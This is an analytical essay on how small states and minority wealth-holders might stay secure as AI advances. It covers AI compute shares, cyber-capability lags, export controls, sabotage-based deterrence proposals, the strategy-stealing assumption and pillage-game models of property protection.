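The rule against conquest has protected whole states better than parts of them. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) found that attempts to conquer parts of states remained much more common than earlier studies had recognized. Attackers increasingly took small areas, often with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then tried to avoid a war. This pattern is close to what Fearon's model predicts, and it suggests that owners are at risk when their wealth lies in a remote place that their allies might not fight for.

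Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger challenge to the rule against conquest. That September, Russia declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, and in October the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to reject the annexation. Fazal argued in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that the rule's future depended on how the world responded to the war. Votes and sanctions showed that most governments still supported the rule, but they did not make Russia withdraw.

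American support for the rule has also become less certain. In February 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution condemning Russia's invasion. The resolution passed with 93 votes, 50 fewer than the one in 2022. The texts differed, so the fall partly reflects disagreement about how to end the war. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), warned that the ban on using force could collapse, citing President Trump's threats to take Greenland and the Panama Canal. Threats are weaker evidence than conquests, but these matter more because they came from the state that did most to enforce the rule.

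A minority owner gains more from this rule than a great power does, because the rule protects states regardless of their share of the world's wealth. The owner also has little influence over whether the rule lasts. If violent state death returned even to half its pre-1945 rate, an average state would have about a 13% chance of dying violently within 50 years.

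## Countries without the best AI: computing share and national security

A country with much better AI than its rivals might be able to coerce them without conquering them, for example by breaking into their power grids or cutting off services they rely on. Even rich countries have reason to worry about this, since almost every one of them has only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

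### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates which companies own them. The figure for the first half of 2026 comes from 何's news report on the same customs data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

| Location or owner | Share of AI computing power |
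|---|---|
| United States, chips acquired since 2022 | 72% |
| United States, chips acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% |
| China, chips acquired since 2022 | about 10% |
| All other countries, chips acquired since 2022 | about 18% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, end of 2025 | 71% |
| Google alone, end of 2025 | about 25% |
| All Chinese companies, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% |

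Traditional American allies have little AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI data centers in operation.

A country can buy a lot of computing power and still lose share quickly. In May 2026, the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose a rich country has 2% of that, or the equivalent of 400,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about that much in 2024, though OpenAI had 1.7 million a year later. The world total has grown 3.3 times a year since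 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That growth should eventually slow to about 2.5 times a year, the rate at which chip sales have grown since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the country adds 50% a year while the world total grows 2.5 times, it will have 1.35 million after three years but only 0.4% of the total.

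A government also does not necessarily control the computing power on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists nine positions in the AI supply chain held by companies based in Switzerland, but only one hosted on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, it lists one position held by the country's firms and four hosted on its territory. Neither being home to the company nor hosting the position is enough to give a government control.

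### A lag of about three months

Despite China's small share of computing power, its best models are not far behind the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, but it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model.

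Open models' lag has been fairly steady. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. But the estimate depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on another index, ahead of the closed model that Raschka treats as its equal and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, so the gap between what a government can download and what the leading companies have is probably larger.

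### Flaws in a rival's systems

The same lag in months matters more when progress is faster. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, then the longest tasks that AI can complete in a country t months behind are shorter by a factor of 2^(t/4.7). In October Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, which makes the factor 2.4 to 2.8. A lag of four months, the low end of AISI's July estimate, would make the factor 1.8.

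Progress may have sped up since February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a new trend had begun. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours, so those tasks can barely measure more capable models. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the research group METR's data on a broader range of software tasks, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included.

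| Doubling time | Factor for a 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4.0 months (METR's data with Mythos Preview) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Whether a country can stay safe with a constant lag depends on what it has to protect. Suppose that each time the length of the tasks a model can do doubles, the model can find 10 more flaws in the software that runs a power grid. With a lag of seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader can find about 15 flaws that the country's own models can't. But if the hardest flaw in the software would take an expert 100 hours to find, the country's models will be able to find it seven months after the leader's can. The country is in danger until it fixes that flaw, but after that a fixed level of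 defense is enough, because better models give the leader no more flaws to find.

If the grid's operators keep adding code with flaws of every difficulty, the number of flaws stays at 15, though the flaws themselves change. A doubling time of 4.0 months would raise the number to 17 or 18. A country can therefore gain more security by keeping its most important software small and stable than by shortening its lag by a month. It can't do this everywhere, because some old equipment can't accept updates.

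The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. This is evidence that AI helps such groups, but not that any state has forced a concession from another because its AI was better.

### Weapons and intelligence

A fixed defense would be less useful against a rival that used AI to build weapons faster. In the air-defense example, an enemy that doubled its output this way from 10 missiles a day to 20 would use up the defender's interceptors in 16 days instead of 32. The defender would have to increase its own production to keep up.

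The evidence for this danger is mostly forecasts. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) predicts that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field, would have better drones, missile defenses and nuclear weapons. According to Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), the US government has cited autonomous weapons, logistics and military planning as reasons to control chip exports. Neither source shows how much AI has sped up production so far. In the 2026 war with Iran, factory capacity limited the supply of new interceptors, and a better design does little good until someone has built a factory to make it.

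A lead in AI would help a country uncover some secrets more than others. Sound encryption protects messages however much computing power an eavesdropper has. But encryption can't hide convoys, airfields or nuclear forces, so their secrecy depends on how well one side's camouflage works against the other's sensors and analysis. A lead in AI also doesn't guarantee good intelligence. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials, even though the United States had far more computing power and had been watching Chinese AI for years.

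### Cutting off chips and models

Cutting off access is the best-documented way for a country to use a lead in AI against others. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has not been able to replace them with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

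Smuggling has weakened the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s was smuggled in through 2025, about a third of China's total, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The Chinese government holds back some imports, and Crawford cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong for the government's approval.

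Export controls have clearly limited China's computing power, but with 10% of the total, China has still produced a model about three months behind the best. A country's share of computing power is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its models. It is a better guide to how many copies of a model the country can run at once, which matters for searching millions of lines of code or controlling thousands of drones.

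A country that owns its chips can keep using them even if it is cut off from buying more. If the world's total computing power grew 2.5-fold each year, the country's share would fall by 60% a year, but its hospitals and security teams would still have the AI they had before. A country that rents access to a foreign model could lose it on the day of the order, as happened to users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered both suspended in 2026. A modest reserve of chips and downloaded models is therefore enough to keep essential services running, though not to keep up with the leader.

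### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. Rivals would threaten to sabotage a project that came too close, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, because no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. The proposal therefore aims to make the threats less dangerous, for instance by improving communication between rivals and building data centers far from cities.

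A saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. AI Frontiers doubts that governments could tell when to act. They can count chips and data centers, but advances in algorithms, such as those DeepSeek credited for R1, are much harder to see. Progress could be too quick for spies to follow, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. It is also hard to distinguish spying to monitor a project from spying to copy it.

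When a danger is rare, many of the alarms about it are false. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance, and that spies detect 90% of these bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About 73% of their alarms would be false, and acting on a false alarm could start a war.

Other critics doubt that the threats would be stable. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, and that it makes miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that a frightened superpower would consider sabotage, but the sabotage might not work, and the superpower might choose the wrong moment.

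MAIM is even less useful to a smaller country, which would have to threaten a state that could easily retaliate. The leading state could also move its AI work elsewhere, since even OpenAI used less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Countries that host data centers for a superpower may also become targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival, much as American bases in the Gulf attracted Iranian missiles.

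### Allies and pooled computing

Most rich countries without leading AI companies are American allies, and some of their organizations received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. While access lasts, an ally's model is as useful for finding software flaws as a country's own. But the supplier can withdraw access, and countries that depend on it may struggle to refuse the supplier's demands on other matters.

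Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose that democracies combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build data centers in more places. In their financial model, construction speed matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if the price of its electricity doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because projects move fastest there, and Germany ranks lowest. India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster. A rich country that wants more computing power should therefore probably speed up permits and grid connections before it offers subsidies. But the coalition's data centers would still mostly run American chips, so membership would give countries more influence but not independence.

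Middle powers could also pool their computing power without the United States. If all countries other than the United States and China pooled half of their 18% share, they would have the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s, slightly more than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI spent only about half of its computing power on research and training that year, so the pool could in principle support a leading laboratory. In practice, American cloud companies own some of these chips, and other customers already use many of them. OpenAI also quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate a pool that took a year to organize would start with about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity.

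Some middle powers have a different kind of leverage because the leading AI countries depend on them. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable chip. Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 137 elements and find that national policies usually name the familiar ones, such as language models, and overlook materials, packaging and networking equipment. A country that supplies something a leading country can't quickly replace could threaten to withhold it if that country cuts off access to its models. Withholding it would also hurt the supplier's own exporters, and the threat would weaken as the leading country found other suppliers.

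### Running someone else's model

Open-weight models are the cheapest option, and a country can adopt them without anyone's permission. The model described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) has the same base as a predecessor with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Allowing 50 per copy to leave room for the computation, a country with 400,000 H100s could run 8,000 copies. This would give it a lot of capacity to check its own software, and no foreign supplier could switch it off.

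The country would still depend on what developers choose to publish. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing it. This makes the model less useful to attackers, but also to defenders who need to know which of a thousand reported flaws are dangerous. If developers stopped publishing their best models, existing copies would keep working but soon fall behind. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a year without a new release would multiply the gap in cyber tasks by almost six. So open-weight models can help a country reach saturation where that is possible, but they protect it less where it has to keep pace.

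### How fast a lead becomes power

A better model adds to a country's power only when its armed forces, agencies and firms use it. They have to buy it, test it, train people and change how they work, and all of this usually takes longer than the few months that separate the best models. On this view, institutions and adoption set the pace more than capability does. Use of AI already differs greatly between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses it in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. (These figures are about ordinary users, so they say little about armies.)

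Suppose the leader's military needs 24 months to put a new model into service. A rival's models are three months behind, but its military needs only 12 months. The rival's soldiers then use AI that is 15 months behind the best, while the leader's soldiers use AI that is 24 months behind, so the rival's army has better AI even though the country's newest models are worse. A rich country with a small share of the world's computing power could therefore gain more from faster procurement than from more chips.

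Slow adoption gives a country the most time when its rival has to build things. New missile factories take years, and satellites can photograph them. Hacking gives much less warning, because an intelligence agency needs only a small team and access to the model. A government can also cut off chips or models with a single order. Hacking and cutoffs deserve attention first, and hardened software, stored chips and downloaded models help most against them.

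The argument from slow institutions would be weaker if AI agents took over much of the work of adoption, or if AI greatly accelerated AI research, which Bengio and colleagues consider plausible before 2030. If the doubling time then fell from 4.7 months to one month, a three-month lag would leave a country behind in capability by a factor of 8 instead of 1.6, with far less time to fix its software before the leader could attack it.

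## Minority owners when every AI obeys its owner

Suppose every AI system has intent alignment, meaning that it tries to do what its owner wants, and people own AI systems in proportion to their wealth. A person with 1% of the world's wealth then has 1% of its AI, and each of their systems is as good as anyone else's. Unlike a country with older models, this owner is behind only in quantity. The question is whether 1% of the world's AI is enough to protect 1% of its wealth.

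### Copying the best strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world where AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The assumption is that whatever such an AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. For example, if the AI makes money by building chip factories, a human's loyal AI can build them too, and the human keeps the profits.

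Christiano credits the underlying argument to Jessica Taylor. If an AI holds 1% of the wealth, the humans can be divided into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI. If all 100 parties compete equally well for a fixed prize, each can expect a hundredth of it, so the humans together can expect 99%. By the same reasoning, a human owner with 1% of the wealth should expect to keep 1%.

But the argument is much weaker for the 1% than for the 99%. If the parties vote on who gets what, 99 of them can vote to take everything from the other one. Christiano notes that a majority can copy a minority's strategies for helping people with similar values, but a minority can't copy the majority's, and that a large majority can also stop a minority. A minority owner can therefore copy what one party can do alone, such as investing, but not what requires many parties.

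Christiano doesn't believe the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail. The first is that people can't build AI that obeys them, which doesn't apply here. The table gives the other ten, with a guess at what each would mean for a small human owner.

| Why copying may fail | What it could mean for a small owner |
|---|---|
| Values change between generations | Heirs may want different things from the owner |
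| Institutions pursue goals of their own | The fund that manages the wealth may serve its managers |
| Humans are easy to kill | Rivals can threaten the owner's life |
| Humans are easy to manipulate | Rivals can work on the owner instead of the owner's AI |
| Some ideas persuade people more easily than others | Allies may drift toward whoever has the simplest message |
| Threats can pay in bargaining | An owner who would never destroy anything gets a worse deal |
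| Reckless people take risks that others won't | The owner loses ground to people who gamble with everyone's safety |
| Some groups coordinate better than others | Many small owners with different aims face a large owner with one plan |
| Influence may work through simulated worlds | Probably nothing |
| People want things besides influence | The owner spends while others save |

Christiano still considers the assumption a good enough approximation to act on. That seems more reasonable for humanity as a whole than for one small owner. Some of these problems affect large human owners as well as small ones. A billionaire is also easy to kill, but can afford more guards.

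### The owner who spends

The argument doesn't cover an owner who spends most of their returns, because that owner isn't copying the strategy of growth. Christiano considers a milder version of this problem, in which an AI starts with 1% of the resources and uses all of them to gain influence, while humans use only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 unit against 9.9 and ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time loss and suggests that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. A minority owner can't tax anyone, and one who keeps spending most of their returns loses share every year, as in the opening example.

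Such an owner could limit the damage by dividing the holding, though Christiano doesn't discuss this option. In the opening example, the owner has 1 unit, earns 10% a year and spends 0.08 in the first year. Suppose they put 0.2 into a fund that reinvests everything and live on the returns from the other 0.8, which also come to 0.08. After 50 years, the fund has grown to about 23 units and still holds 0.2% of the world's wealth, about nine times the share they would otherwise have had. However, their spending stays at 0.08 a year instead of rising gradually to about 0.22.

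Obedient AI may not insist on such a plan. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objects that AI respecting its owner's mistakes will do much worse than AI working toward what the owner would want after careful thought. Christiano replies that the instruction he has in mind is closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". AI with that instruction would save. But AI told to make its owner comfortable might obey while letting the owner's share shrink to almost nothing.

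### Threats and waste

The symmetry argument also assumes a zero-sum contest, in which one side can gain only what another loses. Threats break this assumption because they can leave everyone worse off. In Christiano's example, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The other 99% want the world to survive, so they can't copy the threat.

Even two owners with identical options can end up with very different results. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 10, and each can take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning the prize and a 40% chance of destroying it. The reckless owner cares only about winning. The cautious owner values the other's win at 7, because the prize would at least survive. The cautious owner moves first and can gamble, wait or give up. The reckless owner then has the same choices, and if both wait, a coin toss decides who wins.

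The reckless owner will gamble if they get the chance, because a 60% chance of 10 is worth 6 and a coin toss is worth only 5. For the cautious owner, waiting is therefore worth 4.2, gambling 6 and giving up 7, so they give up and the reckless owner wins without taking any risk. An owner who mainly wants to live well probably has the cautious owner's preferences.

Wasteful competition is another exception, and it can favor small owners. Suppose new resources appear that are worth as much as all existing wealth. Existing holdings are safe, and each side wins a share of the new resources equal to its share of total spending on the contest. An owner with 1% of existing wealth does best to spend all of it. A single rival with the other 99% does best to spend 9% of existing wealth, because any further spending would cost more than it won. The small owner gets a tenth of the new resources and ends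 up with about 5% of all wealth. But if 100 equal owners compete, each spends 99% of what they have to win a hundredth of the new resources, and nobody ends up much richer.

One reply to the zero-sum objection is that, once AI is obedient, people who care about the distant future will mostly be dividing resources they can't do much to increase. If so, the exceptions may be few enough to consider one by one. The reply is plausible for the distant future, but it doesn't help an owner who faces a credible threat next year.

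### Idle owners and new fortunes

An owner who saves could still fall behind by holding the wrong assets. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in most societies and usually controlled politics too. Within a century or two they had become a minor force, through revolution in some countries but peacefully in many others. They declined even though they had seemed well placed to own the new economy, since factories, canals and railways needed large investments.

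Much of the growth came from new kinds of capital that belonged to new people. An aristocrat who owned a piece of every estate in the country would still have owned no part of the steel mills. An investor today has a similar problem with start-ups, which can become very valuable before outsiders can buy shares. These losses compound, and faster growth makes them happen more often. If the old owners keep 99% of their share each time a new industry overtakes the old ones, they still have 95% of it after five rounds, compared with 3% if they keep half each time.

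Landed aristocrats lost wealth relative to industrialists, but many of their descendants are still rich. Obedient AI would have removed part of the aristocrats' problem, because an aristocrat's AI could have understood steelmaking as well as any industrialist's AI. But it would have had to persuade its owner to sell the land. Other humans overtook the aristocrats, so this history may be better evidence about idle and active human owners than about humans and AI.

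Owners can also lose their property by force. Legal title protects them only as long as courts, police and soldiers uphold it. Today, a ruler who wants to rob a minority has to persuade many people to help, and some of them may refuse. If the police and soldiers are AI systems that obey whoever commands them, the ruler doesn't have to persuade anyone. Solving intent alignment could therefore make a small owner less safe, depending on who commands the AI.

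### Who counts as the owner

An AI company's shareholders own the company, but they can't give its AI orders. The AI obeys whoever decides how to train and instruct it. If executives with 5% of the shares make those decisions, they control all of the company's AI, and the other shareholders get dividends and an occasional vote. The assumption that everyone has loyal AI in proportion to their wealth therefore leaves out a large practical problem, which is that someone can own a lot of AI but control almost none of it.

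People can already hold legal title to something without controlling it. In 1990, Kuwait's officials needed other governments' permission to use the country's own investments, and customers who had paid for Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access when the US government ordered its suspension. An owner with their own chips and a downloaded model has more control over them than over shares in a leading AI company, even if the shares are worth far more.

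Governments could try to narrow the gap. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of supporting people after AI and robots can do nearly all work, and rank them by how much control they give people over capital:

| Arrangement | What people control |
|---|---|
| Voluntary giving by the rich | Nothing |
| Basic income, paid by the state | Their votes for the politicians who tax companies |
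| A state investment fund that pays dividends | Their votes for the government that holds the shares |
| Personal shares for every citizen | Dividends and perhaps shareholder votes, wherever the company moves |
| Personal shares in equipment with a kill switch | The power to shut down or even destroy the equipment |

Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switch may sound cartoonish and include it mainly to show control at its most extreme. They compare it to a strike, in which workers withdraw their labor. They also think the fear of relying on the state may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor isn't considered very valuable, especially the elderly.

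A strike by someone with 0.02% of the world's capital would hardly frighten anyone. But a kill switch could deter a robber by destroying the wealth the robber wants. In the profit test from the opening section, an owner whose switch would destroy 80% of the wealth needs only a fifth of the attack-cost ratio they would need without it, whatever their share.

A robber may doubt that the owner would use a switch that destroys the equipment, because using it wouldn't get the equipment back. An automatic switch would be more believable, but it could go off by accident, and a hacker could use it for blackmail. It also wouldn't deter a rival who wants the owner's equipment out of the way.

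### The fear of being next

Powerful owners may have their own reasons to leave small holdings alone. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says he wants to give future AI systems with lasting goals the right to own property and earn wages. He expects that they would then avoid robbing humans, because theft would make all property less secure, including their own.

Assadi's main example is Alaska. Its property is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it all, gaining about $20 billion each on average. He argues that they don't because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property have less reason to work or invest.

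He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. This is weak evidence about what happens when a few small owners are robbed, because Russia was also fighting a civil war and the Bolsheviks took property from almost every large owner at once.

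Filan doubts that the argument would protect humans who produce nothing. AI systems could take property only from useless owners, so useful owners would have nothing to fear. Assadi answers that today's useful AI will be obsolete one day, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that the useless lose everything. Filan suggests that AI systems might avoid becoming obsolete through upgrades, which may be much easier for them than for humans.

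The argument is more convincing in one respect when applied to large and small human owners. If obedient AI does all the work, the richest human is as idle as the poorest, so the rich can't support a rule against idle owners without endangering themselves. Their children may also be much less powerful than they are.

But the rich could choose a different group to rob, such as foreigners, political opponents or everyone whose holdings are below a certain size, and feel fairly safe themselves. Seizing property might also do less economic damage than it did in Russia, because obedient AI keeps working whoever owns it. Seizures could still discourage investment, though less if large investors are confident they are exempt. Assadi's argument therefore probably applies most strongly to owners whom robbers can't easily single out, such as those who hold the same investment fund as everyone else.

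### Three owners and no police

Other owners' fear of being robbed next helps a victim more if it makes them join the victim's defense. Jordan's *Pillage and property* (2006) models a world without police, in which any group can rob any weaker group at no cost and always succeed. In the simplest version, a group's strength is its total wealth.

Suppose three owners have 50, 25 and 25. The largest can beat either of the others alone. If it robs one and the other doesn't intervene, the largest has 75 and can then take the last 25. An owner who foresees this will join the first victim. Together the two have 50, as much as the largest, so the robbery fails.

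Jordan calls a set of divisions of wealth stable if no robbery can turn one of them into another, but every division outside the set can be turned into one inside it by some robbery. *Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates the main result that, when wealth is the only source of strength, the stable divisions are exactly those in which every share is zero, the whole, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. An owner with a tiny share can therefore be safe. If four owners hold 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent of the wealth, each of the two smallest has a reason to protect the other from the owner with 25 percent, and all three have a reason to unite against the largest. The halving can continue, so even an owner with about a thousandth of the wealth could have a place in a stable division.

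But small changes in the shares can ruin this protection:

| Shares | What happens if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25 | Nobody can safely rob anyone |
| 51, 24.5, 24.5 | The largest beats the other two together and takes everything |
| 48, 26, 26 | The two small owners rob the largest and end up with 50 each |
| 50, 30, 20 | The middle owner robs the smallest, and the largest does nothing |

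The last row is the most worrying for a consuming owner. Suppose two small owners start with 25 each, and one spends until their share falls to 20 while the other's rises to 30. The owner with 30 can now rob the owner with 20 and reach 50. The largest owner has 50 throughout and isn't in danger from an equal, so in the model it has no reason to help. In practice it might help to avoid having an equal rival, but the victim can't count on that.

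An owner's safety depends as much on what owners expect of each other as on their shares. If the second small owner believes that the largest will stop after one robbery, it stays neutral and then loses everything too. The first victim would do just as badly if the largest could make a binding promise to share the loot with the second owner and never attack it, which would leave those two with 62.5 and 37.5. If the promise can't be enforced, the second owner should refuse. Jordan's model has no binding promises, but AI systems that could prove what they will do might make them possible.

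Potential allies also have to be able to reach each other. In Jung's version, owners live in different regions and can combine their strength only in the same place. If they don't look ahead, some divisions that favor the largest owner become stable, such as 60, 20 and 20 with the two small owners in different regions. Jung considers such results implausible because the largest would eventually take everything. If the owners look ahead, distance doesn't affect which divisions are stable. Protecting owners is also harder when they aren't equally good at fighting. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* finds that, if strength depends linearly on wealth but some owners are stronger than others with the same wealth, three owners can all keep something in a stable division only in special cases.

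These results are fragile partly because robbery costs attackers nothing and the slightest advantage guarantees success. If attackers instead need more than one and a half times the defenders' wealth, the largest owner needs more than 60% of all wealth to beat everyone else together, and the owner with 30 can no longer rob the one with 20. All four divisions in the table become safe if bystanders still help the victim. Even a modest advantage for defenders gives a coalition room for error, though the coalition still needs members who expect to be robbed next.

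### Data, money, land and the person

The four sources of protection are saturation, attacks that use up more resources than they yield, retaliation, and help from others. A small private owner can use them to different degrees for different possessions.

Data is the easiest thing to protect in absolute terms. A sound encryption key protects it however rich the rival is, unless the rival finds a weakness in the encryption first. A loyal AI can help the owner keep the software that handles the key small and free of flaws, and the owner can store important files on a computer with no network connection.

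Money is mostly a record that someone else keeps, so it depends on third-party protection. Dividing it between countries makes losing all of it less likely. If five countries each hold an equal share of a fortune, and each has a 10% chance of seizing its share within 50 years, the owner has a 41% chance of losing something but only a 0.001% chance of losing everything. Both chances would be 10% if one country held it all. This assumes that the countries decide independently, which they may not do if they all answer to the same great power. Digital coins can be held without a bank, but their owner still depends on a secure key and on other people running the network honestly.

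Land can't be moved or hidden. Fences, cameras and guard robots may make attacks unprofitable for ordinary criminals, but a private owner can't hold a farm against an army and has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The owner depends on the state that governs the land, and that state may give up remote territory in a bargain with a stronger neighbor. A minority owner who wants to be safe should probably hold little land, or hold it in the middle of a country whose allies would fight for it.

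The owner may be the weakest point. An AI that always obeys its owner will also obey an owner with a gun to their head. Kidnappers and con artists can therefore get around strong protection for data and money, as the kidnapping of Ledger's co-founder showed. One remedy is to require two of three trusted people to approve any large transfer. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of capturing or deceiving each of them, the chance of getting at least two is about 0.7%. Another remedy is a waiting period, which gives the police time to act. With either remedy, the AI sometimes has to refuse its owner's orders because the owner earlier asked it to.

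### Owners around other stars

Some futurists expect settled star systems to be easy to defend. An invasion would take years even from the nearest star, and the attackers would have to carry everything they needed, including fuel to slow down, while the defenders could use the energy of a whole star. If this is right, an owner with one star could be safe from an owner with a billion, at least from conquest. The main doubt is that an attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to slow down. At half the speed of light, each kilogram would strike with the energy of about three megatons of TNT, as much as a large nuclear bomb. At 99% of the speed of light, a weapon from the nearest star would arrive only about two weeks after the light from its launch. The owner might then need a way to retaliate, or somewhere else to live.
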